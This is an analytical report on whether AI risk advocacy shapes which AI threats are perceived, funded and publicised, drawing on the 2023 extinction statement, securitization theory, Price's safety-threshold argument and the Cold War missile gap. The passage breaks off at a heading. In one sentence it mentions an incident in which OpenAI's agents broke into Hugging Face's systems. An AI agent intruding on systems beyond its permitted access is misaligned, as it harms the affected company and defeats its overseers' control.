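# Does Risk Advocacy Shape Which AI Threats Are Perceived, Funded and Publicised?

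## The question and the people in the dispute

Risk advocacy is public effort to get other people to act on a danger, or to dismiss it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the people who do this often also study the danger, raise money to study it and staff the bodies that manage it. Critics suspect that their advocacy helps shape how the public perceives AI threats. The advocates mostly answer that the threats exist with or without advocacy and that somebody has to report them. Both sides can cite the same evidence, a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023.

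The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of its release. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed.

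The term "existential risk" covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship from which nobody could recover. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to use the term only for extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate are arguing about.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, presented the sentence as a report of existing concern. The public "deserves to know what the stakes are", he told the Australian broadcaster ABC, according to Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*. He told Roose it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had so far worried only in private. But the organisers were also open about wanting to change the debate. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a forum post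 from the same day, expressed their hope of bringing existential risk from AI "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people feel able to discuss. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) combines both aims. It says that the signatories are "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, and that the statement "affirms" a worry that 61 percent of Americans already held.

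Other readers thought the statement was setting a bad priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, and that the executives who had signed stood to gain power from the regulation they were asking for. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had noted the Center's opaque funding and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then taken part when legislators wrote them.

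One signatory, in a later comment under the forum post, credits the one-sentence statement with making existential risk discussable and describes showing it on a slide to officials and business leaders. The signatory has a stake in the matter, and no measurement backs the claim. Lazar and colleagues point out that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had mentioned extinction risk before the statement appeared, so attention to the risk was already growing.

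### Who takes part

Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute try to influence voters and lawmakers. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify because it describes its mission as research, field-building and advocacy.

Much of the money and staff behind AI risk advocacy comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar or per hour. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Its best-known AI funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Zachary Robinson, who heads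 the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has.

Safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to measure what those systems can do. Some work at universities or non-profits, and many work for the companies whose products worry them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the technology, compete to improve it and warn about its risks. In 2023, the British and US governments each set up an AI safety institute.

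Some critics think all this attention should go to immediate harms, which AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job loss. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is among the most prominent. These critics are also trying to get people to act on a danger, so this report counts them as risk advocates.

Like Hendrycks, people who campaign against AI regulation warn of a threat, though to something different. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with ties to effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) sets out the administration's case that the safety worldview would put America at risk of falling behind China.

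The roles overlap a lot. Dario Amodei signed the 2023 statement as chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI models. Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, works there. Scribner adds that early staff and funders of Anthropic had deep ties to effective altruism, though neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

### Belief, money and print

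Advocacy might shape what people believe, what gets funded or what gets published. These are better not grouped together as "attention", because they involve different people making different decisions, and the record shows that they have changed separately.

Threat perception covers both what the public, experts or officials think about a danger and how high they rank it. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes 2026 figures from the pollster David Shor. Some 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but they ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. A campaigner could therefore persuade most of the country that AI is dangerous and still find that few people vote on the issue.

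Funding requires far fewer people to agree. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, years before ChatGPT, when few people took an interest in the risk of human extinction from AI. A single foundation can make such a grant if its own staff believe in the danger. Conversely, even when the public is worried, research goes unfunded unless a donor or a government pays for it.

Publication followed yet another timetable. Three years after that grant, the preface of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Plenty of writing existed, but much of it was informal or non-technical. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics of the existential-risk view get wide press coverage, although hardly any scholarly papers develop their position rigorously.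 Counting headlines would therefore make the critics seem much more prominent than counting journal articles would.

Evidence about one outcome therefore does not settle the others. For example, we cannot tell from an experiment in which a frightening article raises readers' worry whether any foundation changed its grants, or from grant records what voters fear. The possible causes other than advocacy also differ by outcome. For public belief and press coverage in 2023, the obvious one is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which put a capable AI system in front of millions of people who had never heard of the Center for AI Safety, but that release cannot explain a grant from 2017.

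### Found, made or selected

One view is that advocates discover threats that exist whether or not anybody looks for them, and that the people closest to the technology tend to see them first. Hendrycks compared AI with pandemics, which were dangerous before COVID-19 even though the public wasn't paying attention to them. Supporters of this view also note that speaking out can require sacrifice, as when Hinton left Google so that he could talk more freely. Thezvi argues that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their employees from discussing the subject. This is a fair objection to the crude version of the marketing theory, though a chief executive may well want to do the talking himself and keep the staff quiet.

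The opposite view, that advocates create the threats, is held by people who disagree with each other about much else. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists what critics say technology companies gain from extinction talk: their products look powerful, investors take an interest, and executives can appear to welcome regulation that doesn't cover the simpler systems they already sell. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute such talk to ideas rather than sales. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes their label "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping philosophies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they see behind Silicon Valley's picture of the future.

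On the other political side, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blames effective altruism for unfounded panic, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated campaign behind the warnings of 2026, based largely on shared donors, past jobs and the order of events. Even if all these links are real, they would show only that people who knew each other made use of a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Securitization theory, from international relations, offers a more careful version of the "made" view. It concerns how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival.

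A third position is that the dangers are real or at least possible, and that advocacy selects and ranks them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, grant that extinction by a superintelligent machine is not impossible. They compare it with an asteroid strike, which has happened before but on which governments spend relatively little. Legislators pass a limited number of laws a year, money is finite, and people take cues from one another about what deserves notice. Whoever supplies those cues influences the ranking, even if every danger on the list is genuine. Some supporters of AI safety say much the same about their own side. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an effective altruism conference, praised the movement's pioneers to AFP, saying that without them nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

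The distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms, grows out of this position. It needs an extra premise, that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other. Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument step by step. Critics say that extinction talk brings in hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment would not have to distract anybody, since it could pay for work on both present and future harms.

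These positions lead to different expectations. If advocates mainly find threats, concern should rise when AI systems become more capable or do something alarming, including among people with nothing to gain. If advocates mainly create the threats, concern should follow money and campaigns even when the technology does not change. If they select among threats, two dangers with similar evidence should receive very different amounts of attention, with more going to the one whose advocates are better organised. More than one position could be true at once, for different dangers or different outcomes.

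The years before ChatGPT suggest that advocacy alone does not determine which AI risks get attention. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists as early milestones the 2012 founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which has AI as its main topic, and the 2014 publication of Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence*. Lazar and colleagues say extinction risk "went mainstream" in 2023. Before then, a decade of advocacy had built institutes and won grants without bringing the subject into the mainstream. But the advocacy probably did matter once ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention, because the advocates already had a vocabulary and a list of famous names.

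### A claim's origin and its truth

Suppose a man who sells smoke alarms tells a homeowner that the kitchen wiring is faulty. His commission explains why he looked at the wiring and why he mentioned it, but it has no effect on whether the wiring is faulty. Somebody has to open the wall to find that out.

His commission affects how much weight his warning deserves. Suppose one house in ten on the street has bad wiring. If he gives every household the same warning, the chance that a warned house has bad wiring is still one in ten. If he warns nine in ten of the bad houses and one in ten of the sound ones, then among a hundred houses he warns nine of each kind, and the chance is one half. His commission doesn't bring the chance below one in ten in either case. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't by itself make the warning evidence of safety.

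People on every side of the AI dispute mistake facts about the speakers for evidence about AI. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump has dismissed the warnings by saying they come from the same people who predicted disaster from climate change. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant observed that doomsaying suits Sam Altman's marketing strategy. That is a good reason to discount Altman, but not Bengio, a university professor, and it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A list of eminent signatories likewise doesn't show that the warnings are right. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who signed, has no AI model to sell, but he has no special knowledge of AI models either. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper that found the distraction argument wanting, works at the Future of Life Institute. That is a reason to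 check the paper's reasoning carefully, which readers can do.

Richards and colleagues argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that humans would have many chances to step in before that changed. They may be wrong, but their argument is about the underlying danger, meaning how likely and how bad a harm is, whatever anyone says or believes about it. Why a claim became prominent is a separate question, which a historian could answer completely without learning whether the claim is true. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports, so a charge of threat inflation involves both questions. To support the charge, a critic has to compare the warning with what its author could have known at the time.

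## Do security institutions make the threats they manage?

Securitization theorists don't make that comparison when they study how issues come to count as matters of survival. Their theory grew out of a dispute over the word "security", which many scholars in the 1980s wanted to cover poverty, pollution and human rights as well as armies. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver thought they hadn't considered the consequences of using the word. His 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* argued that talk of security still makes people picture an attack and a defence, and gives the state an important role in the response. He wrote that this is not always an improvement for environmental problems.

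### From a claim to exceptional measures

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, so their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the method's steps.

An actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something valuable, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry or a single species, so long as it has a legitimate claim to survive. This declaration, called a securitizing move, has no effect unless an audience agrees that the threat exists and that the proposed response is necessary. The audience may be the whole public or a small political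 and military elite. If it agrees, the actor may do things that ordinary rules forbid, such as suspending civil rights.

An issue can therefore be at one of three levels: most people ignore it, it is an ordinary political matter for budgets and debate, or it is treated as a question of survival, beyond debate. It can also move back down, and members of the school generally hope it will.

The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform actions rather than describe them. For example, a couple who say "I do" at their wedding are getting married by saying it. Wæver thinks "security" works the same way, because an official who uses the word claims a right to use whatever means are needed to block some development.

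Securitization succeeds when the audience accepts the claim, whether or not it is true. A government that persuades parliament to ban a party because of a plot that never existed has successfully securitized the party. An astronomer who correctly warns of an approaching comet, but whom nobody believes, has made a move that failed. Wæver intended this, writing that scholars should not measure national security against "some real or true yardstick" taken from domestic life, and that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

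If a declaration by elites is enough by definition, the audience's role is unclear. The 1998 version lets the audience reject the declaration but gives it little else to do. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* notes that the Copenhagen School assumes a receptive audience that only grants or refuses acceptance. This matters for AI because voters, legislators and the laboratories were all possible audiences for the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and each could accept or reject it separately. The signatories also asked for extinction risk to be a "global priority", which is much weaker than an exceptional measure.

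### Threats without speeches

Dramatic declarations are rare, and most security work consists of patrols, forms and meetings. The Paris School scholars around Didier Bigo, who taught at Sciences Po, think the Copenhagen School pays too little attention to that work. *Security Practices*, an encyclopedia essay Bigo wrote with four colleagues (Balzacq, Basaran et al., 2010), makes the Paris School's case. It describes a field of police officers, soldiers, customs officials, intelligence services and private data companies, who compete with one another within their own countries and form "guilds" across borders.

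On their account, a security agency's authority comes from its expert knowledge of some danger. To produce that knowledge, its staff collect data, which requires deciding what to record and about whom. The agency then uses the records to locate the people on file and sends its officers there. After some years the staff take this picture of the danger for granted, even if nobody planned it. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, writes that many security problems develop "with little if any discursive design".

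Balzacq and colleagues apply this to a change that began in the 1970s, when police forces started to work abroad against terrorism and organised crime, and armies took on counter-terrorism at home. They think the change owed less to crime and violence than to struggles between agencies over professional territory, whereas the usual explanation is that the threats had become global. The agencies still disagreed about methods, but they came to share an image of a global enemy hiding among ordinary people. This account is plausible, but it is a causal claim, and testing it requires figures on violence as well as evidence of rivalry. If attacks spread across borders as fast as the agencies' work did, rivalry would explain less of the change.

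Copenhagen School researchers look for evidence in speeches and votes, while Paris School researchers look in working documents such as database manuals. The Paris approach would examine an AI safety institute's tests, because an institute that tests models mainly for help with bioweapons will learn mainly about bioweapons, whatever its director says in public.

### Lasting risks and threats to everybody

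Some writers had concluded that risk was the new security, because governments were making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at hypothetical dangers. Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, thought that this conflated two kinds of politics. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army at the border, while a risk lies in conditions that make later harm possible, such as dry wood in a forest. A government can repel an army, but it can only manage the risk of fire, and must do so indefinitely. Gaan restates the politics of risk as long-term precaution. Risk-based securitization, then, treats an issue as a lasting source of possible harm, without naming an enemy or invoking emergency powers.

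In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Methmann and Rothe found that international discussions of climate change often use apocalyptic images, but that these images usually lead to risk management and rarely to extraordinary measures. Oels reports that earlier researchers found climate-security alarm had a negligible effect on policy, but argues that studies in the tradition of Michel Foucault detected a change the earlier work had missed. Whether the alarm appears to have had an effect therefore depends on which outcome researchers look for. Someone looking only for a state of emergency over AI could likewise overlook a growing body of testing rules and reporting duties.

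In 2009, Buzan and Wæver added the concept of macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state. Hobson and Corry (2023) give the planet and humanity as examples in *Existential security*. The Copenhagen steps are harder to carry out at this scale because humanity, unlike a state, has no parliament to accept a claim and no police force to act on it. People who warn of human extinction have to persuade many national audiences one by one, and each government may accept that the danger is real and then use it for its own purposes.

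### Three claims about migration

People who say that security institutions "make" threats can mean three claims of very different strength. The weak claim is that institutions choose which dangers get attention and rank them. The middle claim adds that they define the categories in which everyone else sees those dangers. The strong claim, which scholars call constitution, is that naming and managing a threat is part of what makes it the threat it is. Migration to Europe is a good test case for these claims because securitization scholars have studied it for decades.

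Immigration's rise up the security agenda supports the weak claim. Lahav (2013) dates the change to the 1990s, when worries about identity and quality of life combined with fears for physical safety. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western governments linked immigration more closely to crime and security, and it moved to the centre of foreign policy. Huysmans describes a slower process in the European Union, in which each security policy built on earlier ones. Some of the added attention was a response to the attacks, since the hijackers had entered the United States as foreign visitors. Balzacq and colleagues say that almost all Western policy documents on illegal migration and asylum since 2002 have drawn a strong connection to terrorism, which is harder to explain by the attacks alone. They mention this in passing and give no count, but if they are right, officials linked everyone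 who applied for asylum to a danger posed by very few people.

The middle claim is about records and legal categories. The European Union's police and border databases sort the people who enter and move around its territory, and they suit policing that traces and locates the people on file. An official who consults such a database about migration will get information about individuals. In an essay in the journal *Foucault Studies*, Bigo makes a similar complaint about security policy in general, arguing that it produces lists of "persons of interest" instead of the hoped-for indicators of dangerous change. Bigger databases can also produce a detection effect, in which a danger appears to grow because more people are paid to look for it. If a border service doubles its inspectors and finds twice as many forged passports, the number of forgeries may not have changed.

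A traveller whom police stop at a French airport and place in a "waiting zone" is on French soil but has not legally entered France. The zone was at first limited to the airport, but it now also applies when the traveller is taken to hospital or has to visit an office for paperwork. Police can hold people in it for longer than ordinary criminal procedure allows. Balzacq and colleagues stress that parliament created these arrangements through ordinary legislation. No minister had to declare an emergency, although the Copenhagen account would lead one to expect it.

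The strong claim is correct for illegal immigration. Entering a country is illegal only if a law forbids it, so the state's rules are part of what makes an unauthorised entry a breach of security. Bigo, in *Immigration controls and free movement in Europe*, adds that effective border control is nearly impossible for market economies, which must let in goods, capital and services. Governments therefore manage a problem that their own laws define and that they have little prospect of solving.

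But the strong claim does not fit the danger of drowning when an overloaded boat sinks in the Mediterranean. Strict border controls may have led the passengers to take the boat. If so, the institution helped to cause the danger, which is a serious charge, but it did not constitute the danger by naming it. The boat would have sunk whatever officials called the danger, and even if they had never classified the passengers.

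### What a theory of threats can leave out

Critics of securitization theory most often object that an explosion injures people whatever anyone calls it. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* uses the security scholar Rita Floyd's term "objective existential threat" for something that endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". The comet would be such a threat, and without a concept like this it is hard to say what went wrong when nobody listened to the astronomer.

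Constructivists, who study how shared beliefs shape politics, mostly accept that physical dangers such as bombs are real. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* quotes a careful version of their view by Thierry Balzacq and Stefano Guzzini, who say that the existence and management of issues "as security problems" does not "necessarily" depend on objective conditions. On this version, an explosion is a physical event, but its place at the top of a government's list of threats is a social one. This is a good answer, though it makes the theory much less surprising. Balzacq's own book goes further, saying that for securitization theorists no issue is essentially a menace, and that one cannot separate threats from the shared representations through which communities know them. This is true if "menace" means something that a community treats as a menace,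 but false if it means something that could kill people, because a comet could do that whether or not anyone saw it as a threat.

Critics of AI companies have a particular reason to care about this, because many of them accuse the companies of threat inflation, which assumes that a danger has a size apart from what people say about it. Critical Legal Thinking illustrates securitization by pointing out that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments have suspended civil rights over terrorism. The example works because the deaths can be counted without asking what any minister said, but that means it relies on the sort of measure that Wæver told scholars to do without. An annual death toll is also a better measure for road accidents, which happen every day, than for nuclear war, which has killed nobody in most years on record.

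Another worry is that securitisation theory can't explain any threat because it fits all of them. Copenhagen scholars attribute a warning's success or failure to whether the audience accepted it, which only restates the outcome. The additions to the theory can make this worse, because scholars can point to routines when no speech occurred and speak of risk when no emergency followed. *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* finds no coherent method behind more than two decades of case studies, on subjects from AIDS to organised crime. Baele and Jalea (2022), who reviewed the field, see its recent disputes as a moment of questioning, "if not outright doubt".

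Balzacq tries to meet this objection by considering the circumstances in which people speak about security. He divides the field into a "philosophical" version, in which the power lies in the act of saying "security", and a "sociological" one, in which speakers have to persuade people under conditions they did not choose. They may use metaphors, emotions, stereotypes or lies. Whether these work depends on the context, what the audience is already disposed to believe, and how much power the speaker and listener have. His definition also requires the audience to come to feel that something is critically vulnerable and that a response has to start at once.

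Balzacq's version is an improvement because evidence could prove it wrong. If context matters, the same warning from the same sort of person should be more persuasive after a relevant event than before it. Warnings that AI could cause extinction stayed out of the mainstream for a decade, until ChatGPT appeared. This rough test supports his view over the idea that words have a power of their own. But in his theory, outside facts help explain why an audience was persuaded. They don't show how great the danger is, and a favourable context can help a false alarm as easily as a true one.

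Balzacq also makes a moral argument. If leaders help to define threats, they can be held to account for the definitions, not just for failing to stop the threats. This seems right, and it is a good reason to take the middle claim seriously. But blaming a leader for a bad definition requires some idea of a better one, which requires looking at the danger itself.

### Who speaks for humanity

In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears recommended the steps that the Copenhagen School had treated with caution. He argued that governments should pursue "existential security", with humanity as the referent object, so that extinction risks would be treated as urgently as national defence. Hobson and Corry's essay respectfully argues against this idea. Tom Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Olaf Corry drew the distinction between threats and risks.

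Hobson and Corry write that researchers on existential risk have mostly treated risks as objective facts and security as plainly good. They think Sears's proposal is itself a securitizing move, and that it partly creates the "humanity" it sets out to protect. In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilisation have often left some human beings out. The word "humanity" also obscures that some groups produce far more of the extreme risks than others, and that some are far more exposed to them.

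Hobson and Corry also worry about replacing threats with risks as the target of security measures. Exceptional measures against an invading army can end when the army goes home, but there is no natural end to measures against every condition that might one day allow a catastrophe. Their example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. They say it leads to surveillance of the whole planet and to policing people before they have done anything. They also doubt that the language of security can be moved from states to the species, because it developed after the Second World War around sovereignty and an opposition between "us" and "them". Applying it to the planet may indirectly bring in a world state. The people applying it would probably be "a global security elite" working within the present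 international hierarchy.

Most of this is about what could happen, and Hobson and Corry name no government that has yet seized powers in humanity's name to prevent extinction. Their argument is also about power rather than probability, so a reader could accept all of it and still believe that an engineered pandemic or an AI system might kill everyone. They leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective measures or erode normal politics. Holding back has drawbacks too, and Critical Legal Thinking mentions scholars who think the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitize it. Hobson and Corry do establish that the claim "humanity is at risk" doesn't settle who should act or whose freedom should be restricted.

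### How likely must a catastrophe be?

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to found the centre where Hobson works, is more worried about dismissing a danger too soon. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, starts from the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He accuses *Nature*'s editors of forgetting this rule in a 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called warnings about existential risk fearmongering. He says the editors had assembled no body of expertise that could support such a confident dismissal.

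Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For technologies that might threaten the species, Price proposes a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

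The rule has force, but it is hard to apply. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, while a shuttle launch, by the engineers' estimate, carried 0.07. Reducing the expected deaths from extinction to 0.07 would require a probability below one in a hundred billion, and nobody can estimate a probability that small for a new technology. If we simply multiply the size of a disaster by its chance, whoever describes the biggest disaster wins every argument, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

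Price answers that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the problem doesn't arise for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The second answer is enough to justify assessing AI risk, but it depends on expert judgements that Price admits are imprecise and contested. The first is open to the Paris School's objection that expertise about a danger also gives the experts authority. Deferring to the Thiokol engineers is easy to justify because they had designed the part that failed. Price concedes that the link between expertise and the warning is less direct for AI, where there are leading scientists on both sides. He thinks people should disregard attacks on the messengers' motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. This seems fair, but in debates about AI such attacks sometimes do bear on it.

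Much also depends on what a low standard of proof is used to justify. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors admit many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing one is much worse, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who would set a grave danger aside. But the comparison also limits what a low probability can justify. Paying researchers to study an unlikely catastrophe is like keeping a patient in for a few tests. The court's standard looks more suitable for holding a traveller in a waiting zone or watching the whole planet for the next dangerous inventor, because these measures deprive innocent people of their freedom.

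On this reading, Price partly answers Bigo and Delmas-Marty's complaint in *The State and Surveillance* (2011) that security professionals try to reduce all possible futures to one, often the worst. Price asks people to keep considering the worst future, which they can do while considering others too. But he can't avoid ranking them. He would like one community to work on both the immediate and the long-term risks of AI, and he grants that time and money are finite. Several catastrophes will meet a low threshold, and somebody will have to decide which to study first.

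### Which claims survive

The weak claim holds, and even Price's argument depends on it, because every institution with a budget has to choose which dangers to prioritise. But an institution may rank dangers correctly, and a critic needs evidence about the dangers themselves to show that it hasn't.

The middle claim also holds, within limits. The databases and the waiting zones show officials creating categories that later officials then find in the world. But a category can be wrong, as when NASA's managers classed the *Challenger* launch as acceptable and the shuttle exploded. When a danger causes visible accidents like this one, people who misdescribe it will sooner or later learn their mistake. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so a bad category for it could last a long time.

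The strong claim holds for dangers that consist of rules and beliefs, such as illegal entry or a threat to national identity. Some AI threats are partly of this kind. America can "fall behind" China in AI only if somebody has decided that there is a race and where it ends. The claim fails for human extinction, because whether an AI system could kill everyone does not depend on a securitizing actor calling it a threat or an audience accepting that description. Warnings might still affect the danger causally, by leading people to build such a system sooner or more carefully.

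Testing the weak and middle claims therefore requires finding dangers that somebody could later measure without relying on the people who had raised the alarm. One example is the Soviet missiles that American politicians warned of in the late 1950s, which could eventually be counted.

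## Past alarms that could later be checked

Public concern and advocacy usually rise together. This could happen because advocates created the concern, or because a real danger alarmed the public and the advocates separately. Counting the missiles mattered because we can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how large the danger was.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Imagine scoring a hundred dangers on three scales. T is the underlying danger, A is the amount of advocacy about it, and P is how threatening people believe it to be. Belief depends on the other two:

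P = βT + γA + ε

Here β is how much belief rises when the danger itself rises by one unit, for instance because people see accidents. One more unit of advocacy raises belief by γ, and critics and advocates are arguing about the value of γ. Everything else that affects belief goes into the error term ε.

Advocates don't choose their causes by lot, though. Many of them respond to the danger too:

A = δT + u

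The strength of that response is δ, and u covers every other reason for advocacy, such as a rich donor or a gifted speaker. We assume that T, u and ε are unrelated to one another.

A researcher who can't measure T has to compare P with A alone, by fitting a straight line through the hundred points. The slope of the line is the covariance of P and A (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of A (how far it varies by itself). Substituting the first equation for P gives:

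Cov(P, A) / Var(A) = γ + β · Cov(T, A) / Var(A)

Only γ is the effect of advocacy. The rest is the effect of the danger, which the researcher has credited to advocacy by mistake.

The mistake can be large. Let Var(T) = 1, δ = 0.8 and Var(u) = 0.36. Then Cov(T, A) = 0.8, and Var(A) = 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the slope is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, three times the true effect of advocacy (γ). If advocacy had persuaded nobody (γ = 0), the slope would still be 0.4.

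If advocates instead campaigned mostly about small dangers and neglected big ones, so that δ = −0.8, the slope would be −0.2, and advocacy would appear to calm people down.

Including an accurate measure of T in the comparison recovers the true value of 0.2. A rough measure helps less. If its random error has a variance of 0.36, the estimate is 0.4.

One complication in real cases is that advocacy often pays for the measurement of the danger, T, so the detection effect can distort a study's results. In South Korea, clinics began to offer cheap ultrasound scans of the neck around 2000. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at about fifteen times the 1993 rate, while the death rate from it hardly changed. A researcher who used diagnoses to measure the danger would conclude that it had soared and that public worry had merely kept up, and so would underestimate how much the screening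 campaign contributed to the worry. Researchers can address this by recording how much screening took place, or by using an outcome, such as deaths, that doesn't depend on screening. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem when the number of people reporting them grows.

Advocacy may also change the danger. If engineers strengthen a dam because somebody warned that it could fail, the dam holds and the warning looks foolish. Generals who build missiles after a warning about the enemy's may lead the enemy to build more. In both cases, a historian later measures a danger that the response to the warning has changed.

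Researchers can avoid much of this by showing warnings to people chosen at random, but they can't run such an experiment on the Cold War. For large public alarms, the best substitute is a case where the truth about T emerged later.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies responded that December with the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have up to 10 ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ones.

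The agencies had little evidence. They believed that the Soviet Union had launched four rockets from its new test range, two of them carrying satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence officer thought the other two had probably been rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that tests of a particular ICBM had not yet begun.

In February 1960, the US intelligence agencies approved the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. By then they no longer believed in a Soviet crash programme, but they still expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build far more missiles from 1962 onwards. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history by Parkinson and Potter that the CIA released in 2011, compares these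 projections with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 were too high by a factor of 35 to 50. Historians differ over the exact number of missiles, but their differences are small compared with the estimate of 140. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann, reports only two in place at the end of 1960.

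Until January 1960, Thielmann explains, officials made the projections more alarming by comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union *could* build with the number the United States *planned* to build. On that basis, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union might soon have three missiles for every American one.

#### Who gained from the higher figures

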